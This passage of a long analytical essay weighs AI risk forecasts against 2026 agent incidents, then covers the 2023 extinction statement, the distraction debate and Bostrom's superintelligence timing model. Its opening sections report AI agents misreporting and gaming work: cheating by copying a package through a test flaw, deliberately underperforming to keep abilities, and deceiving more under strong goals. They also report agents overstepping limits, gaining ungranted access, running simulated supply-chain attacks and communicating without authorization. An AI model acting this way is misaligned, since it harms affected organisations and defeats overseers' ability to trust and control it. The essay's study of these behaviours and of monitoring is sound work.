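A model might give the expected answer instead of the one it believes is right because it reasons that doing so will keep training from weakening its honesty. A model that wanted only a high score would give the same answer, so researchers cannot tell the two apart from the answer alone. They could distinguish them by telling the model that a grader will score its answer but that nobody will use the result for training. A model that wanted only a high score should still give the expected answer, while one that was protecting its honesty should now say what it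 believes. This test works only if the model believes what the researchers tell it.

### Cheating and deception on other tasks

OpenAI also found cheating on a task that was not a hacking test. An agent that had to recreate a software package obtained the original through a flaw in the testing interface, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. It had first considered whether this was allowed and decided that it was fine.

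Cheating of this kind is usually a sign that the task's score leaves something out. It does not require a stable final goal or a wish for power. It may not simply increase with capability either, since OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorized scope better than the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. Better training could explain this, but so could a stronger model's ability to recognize tests. Researchers would have to compare test results with logs of ordinary use to rule out the second explanation.

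Results also depend heavily on the scenario, so a model can improve on its predecessor and still overstep often in a hard case. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects during British government tests.

An older model, GPT-5, sometimes behaved more as Bostrom feared. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the model deliberately did badly on some tests to keep abilities that helped with a long-term goal. Keeping one's abilities is the kind of instrumental goal Bostrom described, whether the long-term goal came from the model or its instructions.

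Much of the evidence about these models' motives comes from their written reasoning, and training can make that evidence misleading. If a developer penalizes a model for writing about shortcuts, the model may learn to take them without mentioning them, and the developer could lose the best evidence about the model's goals.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Three explanations cover most of these cases. An agent may be doing whatever seems likely to raise its score, it may be mistaken about its situation, or it may have a stable goal of its own. They predict different reactions when researchers change the test:

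| Change to the test | Seeking a score | Mistaken about the situation | Stable goal of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give credit for reporting that a task is impossible | Attacks on impossible tasks mostly stop | Little change while the agent thinks the task is possible | Attacks continue if they serve the goal |
| Show the agent early that a target is real | It continues if the score ignores this | It stops | It continues if the target is useful |
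| Give it an unrelated task | Its behaviour follows the new score | It makes new mistakes | The same unrequested aims reappear |

Anthropic's incidents were an accidental, uncontrolled version of the second test. The research model behaved as if it had been mistaken, but Opus 4.7 did not.

The GPT-5 tests are relevant to the third. Apollo Research found that the model's rate of deception rose from 3.4 to 21 percent when its instructions stated its goal more strongly. This suggests that the model deceived mostly to achieve the goal the researchers had assigned, as Russell would expect. An agent that treats deception as a useful means would also behave this way, so the result supports part of Bostrom's convergence thesis, but not the idea of a hidden final goal.

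Better answers will probably come from studying training. The Decoder reported that after the Hugging Face attack, METR called on companies to investigate which "motives" lay behind serious incidents and how training had produced them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has already found one such pressure in a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack. Agents increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat, and training reinforced the habit.

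### Which forecast fits, and what "near" now means

Russell's forecast explains the most, though none of the forecasts fits perfectly. The agents pursued a score that left out what people cared about, and more capable agents found more damaging ways to pursue it. His remedy, a machine that is unsure what people want and therefore asks, would have helped many of these agents, but it might not have helped the one that took another agent's word as permission.

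The message board is a fair example of the unintended agent that Drexler warned about. OpenAI thinks the unauthorized communication resulted from training that taught agents to cooperate. Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that ordinary monitoring would have caught the attack early and that OpenAI was able to shut it down. But they also expected people to control AI by deciding what access to grant it, and these agents obtained access that nobody had granted.

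The agents' behavior in 2026 supports only the early steps of Bostrom's forecast. Agents gathered resources and tampered with records without being told to. They also got in one another's way, wasted days on a check that did not exist, and had no apparent plan beyond the test. None of these incidents shows a single agent gaining a lasting advantage over people.

When Bostrom's book came out in 2014, someone could reasonably call narrow systems the near problem and superintelligence the far one, because they were different machines. The agents of 2026 are neither narrow nor superintelligent. They have already harmed identifiable organizations, so they are a present harm, and they did it by escaping their developers' control, which is the failure that people who fear superintelligence want to prevent. A monitor that stops an agent from attacking Hugging Face this year is useful against both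 present harms and the loss of control feared from superintelligence.

The risks still differ in the size of the harm, since Hugging Face could rebuild its servers but nobody could rebuild after an extinction. These incidents do not show when superintelligence will arrive, although the skills that would make a loss of control worse are improving fast. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help, even though no one had planted a way in. However, the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and no defenders were active. A setup error described in Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, also gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore does not show what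 the public versions could do against a company that was defending itself.

Someone who wants to put present harm first can therefore no longer set aside loss of control just because it lies in the future. They can still argue that it is less likely to become catastrophic than Bostrom thinks, or that money would do more good for the families in the Dutch benefits scandal. Those arguments depend on probability, scale and how much difference the money would make, and timing matters much less than it did in 2014.

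## The 2023 extinction statement and the charge that it distracts from present harm

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement. Its signatories wrote that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They gave no probability or date, did not mention superintelligence and proposed no policy. They also did not claim that preventing extinction should take priority over reducing present harm. Many critics still objected that such warnings draw attention away from people whom AI is already hurting.

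### The signatories and their critics

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement when it was released, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, along with Stuart Russell and specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Meta's leaders had not signed. In the same release, the centre called it crucial to address the harm that people around the world were already experiencing from AI.

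The list of signatories shows that the fear of extinction from AI had spread well beyond a few philosophers, but not that the fear is justified. Some of the most prominent signatories were warning about technology that their own companies continued to build.

Critics had made their main objection two months earlier. In March the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*. The four had worked together on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media so that people can recognize it, but objected that it ignored the exploitation of workers, the theft of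 data and the concentration of power. They also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifted responsibility from companies to machines. They wanted laws requiring developers to disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce.

Emily Bender, one of the four, and Alex Hanna, a research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, later replied to the extinction statement in Scientific American. *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* listed wrongful arrests, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. It accused AI companies of using imaginary dangers to misdirect regulators. It also described language models as unable to reason. That claim has not held up now that such models prove famous theorems, but a wrongful arrest does the same damage whether or not the software behind it can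 reason.

In July 2023 Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made a more detailed case in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema*. (Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, which owns one of the companies whose heads signed the statement and competes with others.) The writers would let research on extinction continue but object to making it a global priority, because governments pass a limited number of laws each year and researchers cannot study everything. They also argue that giving priority to extinction may weaken work on known harms, while giving priority to known harms does not weaken protection against extinction.

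Richards and colleagues compare the case for prioritizing extinction risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the same reasoning would justify almost any sacrifice. They point out that people spend little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is unlikely.

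This comparison works only if extinction from AI is also very unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. A probability close to 5 percent would justify concern even if the loss were finite. Richards and colleagues think the true figure is far lower, so they disagree with the signatories mostly about probability. The asymmetry also depends on the assumption that work on present problems would deal with the dangers of much more capable systems.

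Brauner and Chan (2023), two researchers who had helped collect the signatures, answered the critics that August in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *TIME*. They rejected the suspicion that the statement was an industry ploy, since most signatories were academics who did not work for industry. They also argued that present harm and extinction risk share some causes. Developers do not know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend, and competition rewards companies that release systems without enough checks.

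Brauner and Chan's examples include the hospital algorithm that used cost as a measure of need and the Dutch benefits scandal. The hospital algorithm fits their account well, but the Dutch case fits less well because officials still reviewed the claims and did much of the damage by applying the law strictly. Brauner and Chan concede that work on present harm sometimes differs from work on extinction.

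### The argument in three premises

To show that talk of extinction does more harm than good, a critic needs three premises:

1. Attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes some of them away from present harm.
3. The loss to people suffering present harm outweighs any reduction in the risk of extinction.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues give the distraction argument its most careful treatment in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) and conclude that it lacks evidence. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the letter calling for a pause, so the analysis comes partly from one side of the dispute.

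Hardly anyone denies the first premise, but it does not imply the second. If ministers spend more time on extinction from AI, they may spend less on something unrelated to AI. A minister who reads about extinction might also ask for a general briefing on AI and learn about benefits software from it. Swoboda and colleagues add that rules for present systems may also reduce future dangers.

They divide the second premise into four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction:

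- **More hype and investment.** Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused this, and consider the release of ChatGPT a simpler explanation.
- **Executives who dominate policy debates.** Executives already had money and influence. In the tobacco and energy industries, they usually played down the dangers of their products.
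- **Companies that talk about the future to avoid the present.** Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence of this. For example, Google's chief executive called biased and inaccurate pictures from the company's image generator "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline.
- **Politicians who legislate for future AI.** In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

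A few examples can refute a claim that something always happens, but they cannot show how often it happens. Critics can also find examples that point the other way. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) notes that cigarette companies used to delay regulation by asking for more research into harm. In this account, AI companies now do so by talking about much larger harms that have not happened yet.

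Kayser-Bril's main example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated the extinction warning and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. According to Kayser-Bril, she pushed some months later to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. This sequence fits the charge, but industry lobbying or a fear of falling behind other countries could explain it equally well. The charge is still common. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Bender telling the BBC that companies point to a future catastrophe so that people overlook environmental destruction and exploited labour.

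Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible. A developer worried mainly about present harm might spend money removing bias from training data, while one worried about extinction might consider that ineffective and spend the money elsewhere.

They do not test the third premise, because the argument they reconstruct ends with the claim that distraction occurs. A warning could distract from present harm and still do more good than harm overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator has 100 inspectors who all work on present harm. After a public warning about extinction, it moves ten of them to the most advanced models. The warning also persuades parliament to pay for 15 more inspectors, five for present harm and ten for advanced models. That leaves five fewer inspectors on present harm and 20 more on advanced models. The change does more good than harm if an inspector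 of advanced models does more than a quarter as much good as an inspector of present harm. Nobody has measured how much good either kind of inspector does, so the third premise remains a judgement about the size of the risks.

### Grants, searches and research papers

If talk of extinction had crowded out attention to present harm, we would expect to see signs of it in laws, grants and research. Swoboda and colleagues take much of their evidence from a December 2023 analysis by an AI governance researcher, who acknowledges working closer to extinction risk than to present harm. The researcher found little sign of crowding out in the months after the spring warnings.

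Google searches for terms such as "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" had grown. In a statistical model of those searches, more interest in extinction was associated with slightly less interest in copyright and slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The researcher admits that the model leaves out other likely causes.

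Funding followed the same pattern. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. But foundations can take more than a few months to change their priorities, and a grant to one organization is weak evidence about total funding.

In universities, the two groups seem to have limited contact. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 2,959 on ethics alone, 2,874 on safety alone and 609 on both. Ethics research clearly continued at these conferences, though the totals cannot show how much of it there would have been without the interest in safety.

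About 83 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same category, and 5 percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two fields. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a category rose to about 91 percent. But the 83 percent figure overstates the separation, because about half of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields.

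### How headlines changed people's worries

Hoes and Gilardi tested the second premise on members of the public. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, that presented AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

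Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the main effects of reading the headlines about existential risk. A dash means the study did not use that measure.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
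| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level even if no effect were real, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests. After the adjustment, only three effects in the table remained significant: the two increases in the first row and the February increase of 0.18 in the second. The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm and, in one study, also more worried about immediate harm.

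The fall of 0.42 in May is the only result in the table that suggests distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the adjustment, with a p-value of 0.051, and the larger June study found no such fall. The June figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one looks unlikely. In June, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely, whichever headlines they had read.

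The experiments cannot show how the warnings affect budgets, because participants can rate both dangers as serious without having to divide money between them. Reading five headlines may also have less effect than years of news coverage, and many participants had probably heard the warnings before. Legislators respond to lobbyists, party leaders and colleagues as well as to what they read. Researchers would have to track hearings, staff time and spending to learn whether warnings about extinction distract legislators, and compare committees that heard the warnings early with similar ones that heard them later.

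### Bletchley, Paris and Delhi

Governments gave extinction the most prominence in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* recounts how the question of extinction reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament that year, while the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. In November, Britain held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, such as misuse and loss of control. The fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organizers said existing international and national processes were better suited to dealing with harms such as bias.

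This is some evidence for the distraction argument, since a summit has a limited number of sessions. But an international summit may be the natural place to discuss dangers that no country can contain alone, while a national regulator can inspect its own country's benefits office.

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, governments moved away from existential risk. The agenda included work, culture, innovation and AI in the public interest. The American vice president, J. D. Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. India called its February 2026 meeting in Delhi the AI Impact Summit and organized it around people, planet and progress. One of its seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI.

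Some of the attention that extinction lost went to work and inclusion, but much of it went to investment and economic growth. If extinction and present harm had competed only with each other for attention, present harm should have gained most of it. People who fear extinction and people who fear biased software may therefore both be competing with governments' desire for growth.

Britain launched an AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute a few days after the Paris summit. The government wanted the institute to concentrate on national security and crime, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Fraud and bias are both present harms, so the government was choosing the institute's priorities by their relevance to security rather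 than by whether the harm had already happened.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that if "safety" meant only preventing future catastrophes, funders would automatically give low priority to research on present harm, and governments would exclude the experts who understand it. Under that definition, companies could also talk about safety while resisting effective rules. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) adds that this narrow definition could make people who doubt forecasts of extinction resist safety measures in general. Its review of published research found much safety work on current systems, such as making them harder to fool.

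### Too remote, or too easy to prevent?

Some people would put present harm first even if warnings about extinction distracted nobody. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that policymakers have limited resources and that dangerous AI is still far off, so they should spend most of their effort on more urgent harms. It cites a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that current methods, scaled up, were unlikely to produce general intelligence. It also found no evidence that AI agents were close to doing research even as well as an ordinary human technician. (Meta donates to Brookings, which says that donations do not influence its findings.)

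That estimate of the distance no longer holds, because AI has since taken over part of the work of improving AI. Brookings also accepts that protection will become necessary as AI approaches general intelligence. By its own reasoning, faster progress is a reason to start working on protection sooner.

Swoboda and colleagues examine two further objections to spending heavily on the risks of superintelligence. According to one, the argument from human frailty, AI can endanger humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, greed or malice, and governments should guard against those anyway, so they need to do little separate work on a machine takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that almost any disaster involves a human failing if traced back far enough, so the advice to reduce such failings is too vague to help. Researchers may have to study takeover scenarios in detail to find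 out which failings matter most.

The argument from checkpoints is that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous machine. The psychologist Steven Pinker advises against building one. Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would need people to run mines, power stations and chip factories, and so would have reason to keep them alive until machines could do all that work. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, suggested that people would notice the danger and turn the computers off, though he has since become more worried about misuse.

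Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could stop a superintelligence once it existed, because it could copy itself, manipulate people and break into computers. This is a good reply to the idea of an easy off switch, but a weaker one to Richards and colleagues' point about factories, since breaking into a computer does not produce a workforce of robots. Intervening before anyone builds a superintelligence looks more promising, but people would have to recognize the danger and agree to stop. No leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023.

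OpenAI missed such a chance before its agents attacked Hugging Face. One of its teams had already noticed the problem, but the leaders who could have acted did not know about it. A checkpoint is useful only if someone notices the problem and tells a person with the authority to act.

### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

Researchers had tried to end this dispute years before the extinction statement. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed that they reconcile around their shared interest in AI. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that each side had practical reasons to follow the other's work. Policies and collaborations that begin by addressing privacy or bias can shape how governments later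 deal with more powerful AI. People working on current problems could in turn use the forecasts and contingency plans of those focused on the long term.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggest using an "incompletely theorized agreement", a method from constitutional law in which the parties agree on what to do and leave aside their disagreement about why. This suits urgent practical problems when nobody can settle the underlying dispute soon. Governments agreed on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way. In AI policy, one person might support independent audits to protect hospital patients, while another might support them to detect agents that deceive their developers.

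Stix and Maas argue from history that a united community has more influence. Scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s largely agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. By contrast, nanotechnology researchers became known in the early 2000s for a public quarrel between the chemist Richard Smalley and Eric Drexler, who later wrote about AI services. These cases make the idea plausible but do not prove that unity caused the success, since people may unite more easily behind a cause that is already likely to win.

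Several measures could serve both aims, including most of those that Brauner and Chan propose. They work equally well for both only if people design them to cover both kinds of system:

| Measure | Against present harm | Against loss of control | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Find bias in hospital or benefits software | Find agents that evade monitoring | Which systems to audit first |
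| Human oversight of important decisions | Gives a wrongly accused family someone who can correct the mistake | Keeps AI from controlling weapons on its own | How much delay to accept |
| Government monitoring of large-scale computing | Does little about small models, such as the Dutch one | Shows who is training the most powerful models | Whether this is the best use of the money |
| Public funding for research outside companies | Pays for studies of effects on workers and patients | Pays for safety tests that companies do not control | How to divide the grants |

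Some of the technical work overlaps too. Roytburg and Miller point out that ethics researchers want AI decisions that people can understand, while safety researchers want to know what happens inside a model. They hope shared conferences and research programmes will help each group use the other's methods.

Other rules would advance one aim at the expense of the other. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on publishing models and training data. These limits make sense if the main danger is a powerful system that cannot be withdrawn once released, but they can also make it harder for outsiders to check models for bias and for small companies to compete with large ones. A government could reduce this conflict by restricting only the most capable models, but it would still have to decide which models those are.

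Even when everyone supports the same measure, people with a limited budget have to choose where to apply it. A regulator that can afford ten more auditors has to decide how many to send to laboratories that train advanced models and how many to offices that use software to judge benefit claims. Its decision will depend on how likely it thinks each harm is, how much an auditor can do about it, and whether it counts only people alive today or also those who might live later.

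## Bostrom's 2026 timing model: how the choice of values changes the priority

A regulator choosing where to place its auditors has to decide whose lives count. On the impersonal view, people who may or may not come to exist count as well as people who exist now, whereas on the person-affecting view only people who exist now count. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* ends by calling the reduction of existential risk our principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". In 2026 he asked when people should launch a superintelligence if only those now alive count, and found that those now alive might gain from accepting a high risk of extinction.

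### Counting everyone who might live

The case for putting extinction first depends on how many people could live in the future. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. The claim holds if the future could contain 10<sup>16</sup> lives, because a millionth of a percentage point is 10<sup>−8</sup>, and 10<sup>−8</sup> × 10<sup>16</sup> is 100 million. Earth alone could reach that total if its population stayed at a billion for a billion years and each person lived for a century. By this reasoning, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs almost any present harm.

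One objection is that nobody can be sure whether a project would raise or lower the risk when the change is so small. Suppose a project has a 51 percent chance of lowering the risk by one in 100 million and a 49 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. It saves two million lives in expectation, but loses two million if the chances are reversed. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking such calculations literally as a guide to policy.

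Other objections are moral. Some philosophers hold that a person who never exists loses nothing, so failing to create happy people harms nobody. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which Bostrom also posted on LessWrong, complained that counting 10<sup>23</sup> possible future people would make everyone alive today negligible. The same commenter cited a survey in which people, when asked in the plainest way, did not find extinction uniquely bad. But people can care less about future generations than about themselves and still care a good deal. Few politicians would be indifferent if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive went on to live happily.

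### Counting only people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) sets future generations aside. He compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die fairly soon if nothing changes. A superintelligence that shared human aims might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

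His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. The average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). After a successful launch, he assumes, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07 percent a year, and at that rate a person would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

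(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If success would give people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life now, each would count double and the limit would rise to 1 − 40/120, or 67 percent.

The 97 percent figure means only that launching at such a risk would give people more years on average than never launching. It does not mean that they should launch at that risk, because waiting for a safer system might give them more years still.

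### How long to wait

Safety research can lower the risk while people wait, but some of them will die before the launch. In Bostrom's second model, everyone has the same yearly death rate before the launch, m<sub>0</sub> = 1/40, and a much lower one after a success, m<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400. The risk of failure starts at p and shrinks at a rate r. If the launch comes after t years, the expected number of years of life is

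E(t) = (1 − e<sup>−m<sub>0</sub>t</sup>)/m<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−m<sub>0</sub>t</sup>(1 − pe<sup>−rt</sup>)/m<sub>1</sub>

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until then by the chance of success and by the 1,400 years that follow.

If the starting risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year removes two percentage points of risk. In the model, 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and each of them loses an 80 percent chance of a very long life, which also comes to two points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best wait is only about eight months. If the starting risk is 50 percent, the first year removes five points of risk and the loss from deaths is about 1.25 points, so the best wait is much longer.

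Bostrom then changes what the years are worth. The table gives his best waiting times when the risk falls by a tenth each year:

| How years of life count | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| As above, and life after success is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years |
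| As above, and each extra year adds less than the one before | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting future years matters a lot because most of the 1,400 years are far away. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, they are worth only about 33 years of life today, while the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. In the simplest model, the highest risk at which launching beats never launching would drop from 97 to 44 percent. A better life after success favors launching sooner, because waiting then postpones something more valuable.

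With a starting risk of 50 percent and no discounting, the best wait before launch is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate speed. If the risk falls by 1 percent a year, the best choice is to launch at once, because waiting achieves so little. If it falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years, and if it falls by 90 percent a year, the best wait is 1.7 years.

These waits depend heavily on the assumed death rate. A rate of 2.5 percent a year would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, but 170,000 deaths a day come to only 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent. Bostrom's single rate gives the right average lifespan by having too many people die early and too few die late. With a rate of 0.8 percent, his formula gives a best wait of almost 11 years in the 20 percent case, instead of eight months. That is somewhat too long, because the death rate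 of people now alive will rise as they age, but the difference suggests that his first table greatly overstates the harm of short delays.

On the impersonal view, the timing should depend on humanity's chances of survival. Ordinary deaths hardly affect it, because new generations replace the old. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cites Bostrom's 2003 argument that a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. But waiting also leaves people exposed to other dangers, such as engineered diseases, which a superintelligence might remove. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, and to raise the total if the risk from AI is comparatively low.

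A similar formula shows how far apart the two views can be. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year until a successful launch removes them, and the risk from AI again starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Humanity then has the best chance of surviving if people wait about 29 years to launch, when the risk from AI is below 1 percent. If the other dangers amount to 1 percent a year, the best wait is about eight years.

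### Reaching the capability quickly, then pausing

In the model so far, the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would fall fastest just after developers had a system capable of superintelligence but before they deployed it widely, because researchers could then test the real system and use it to help with their work. Progress would slow again once they had solved the easier problems. He sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

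In one of Bostrom's scenarios, developers would normally need ten years to reach the capability, while the risk fell by 5 percent a year. Once they had the system, the risk would fall at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months, then 25 percent for a year, then 5 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. This scenario includes discounting, a doubled quality of life and diminishing value for extra years.

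With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best plan is to reach the capability at once, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years, which would leave a risk of about 10.5 percent at launch. If developers cannot speed up, the best plan is to pause for only 3.6 months after the ten years, which would leave a risk of about 8 percent. Hurrying therefore adds about two percentage points of risk but brings the launch forward by nine years, during which about 20 percent of people would die at the model's death rate.

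The case for hurrying depends on a burst of safety progress that Bostrom expects but nobody has measured. It also depends on developers pausing before launch. A company that had raced to the capability might find its rivals close behind and launch without pausing.

Bostrom considers this problem. A leading developer could use up its own lead on extra precautions, and such a pause would end by itself when a competitor caught up. But he puts current leads at a few months, which is less than the 1.3 years in the example. Governments could impose a longer pause, or the United States and China could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check. He warns that such pauses could also backfire:

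- If a pause came too early, people might be less willing to stop later, when it would help more.
- An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes.
- Better chips and methods could accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump when it ended.
- A temporary pause could become permanent.

Bostrom wrote partly in reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, co-authors who want a worldwide ban, but he says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

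Bostrom also models tests that reveal something about how dangerous the system is. Under the best plan, the launch date then depends on the results, so developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

### Future generations, fairness and other medicine

Bostrom leaves future generations out on purpose. In reply to a commenter, he wrote that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance", or the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it could be one part of a more complicated view whose parts are worth studying separately. He had also planned to analyse timing on the impersonal view, but put that off because the paper was already long.

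Even a modest concern for future people changes the result. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the waits for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the case with a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would drop from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 19. (The same reader found a mistake in the paper's first table of waiting times. For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the wait should be about 31.4 years, not 14.3.)

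The main calculations also ignore fairness between people because they use averages. Suppose that only 1 percent of people would receive the life-extending treatments. Average life expectancy after a success would be 0.99 × 40 + 0.01 × 1,400, or 53.6 years. Launching would therefore still raise the average at any risk below 25 percent, even though the other 99 percent of people would face that risk and gain nothing.

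People also differ in how much they have to lose. If success gave everyone 20 extra years, someone with five years left would gain on average if the risk were below 80 percent, while someone with 60 years left would gain only if it were below 25 percent. Bostrom discusses such conflicts separately from his main models, and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait. He does not examine how a launch would divide its benefits between countries or between developers and everyone else.

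Another gap is that Bostrom models what would happen if medicine lowered death rates, but does not estimate how likely that is. If people could live much longer without superintelligence, they would lose less by waiting for it. In his example, a treatment expected within five years would slow age-related decline by 90 percent, and it might then make sense to launch superintelligence only after 50 years. A reader objected that the probability of such medical progress matters as much as the speed of safety research, which Bostrom models in great detail. Narrower AI systems might produce such a treatment, which could give people much of the benefit of superintelligence at far less risk.

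### Who agreed to the operation?

Häggström, who had defended Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, finds the paper reckless. He calls the passage limiting the analysis to existing people a "deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown a policy that readers drew from the paper. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave future generations for later.

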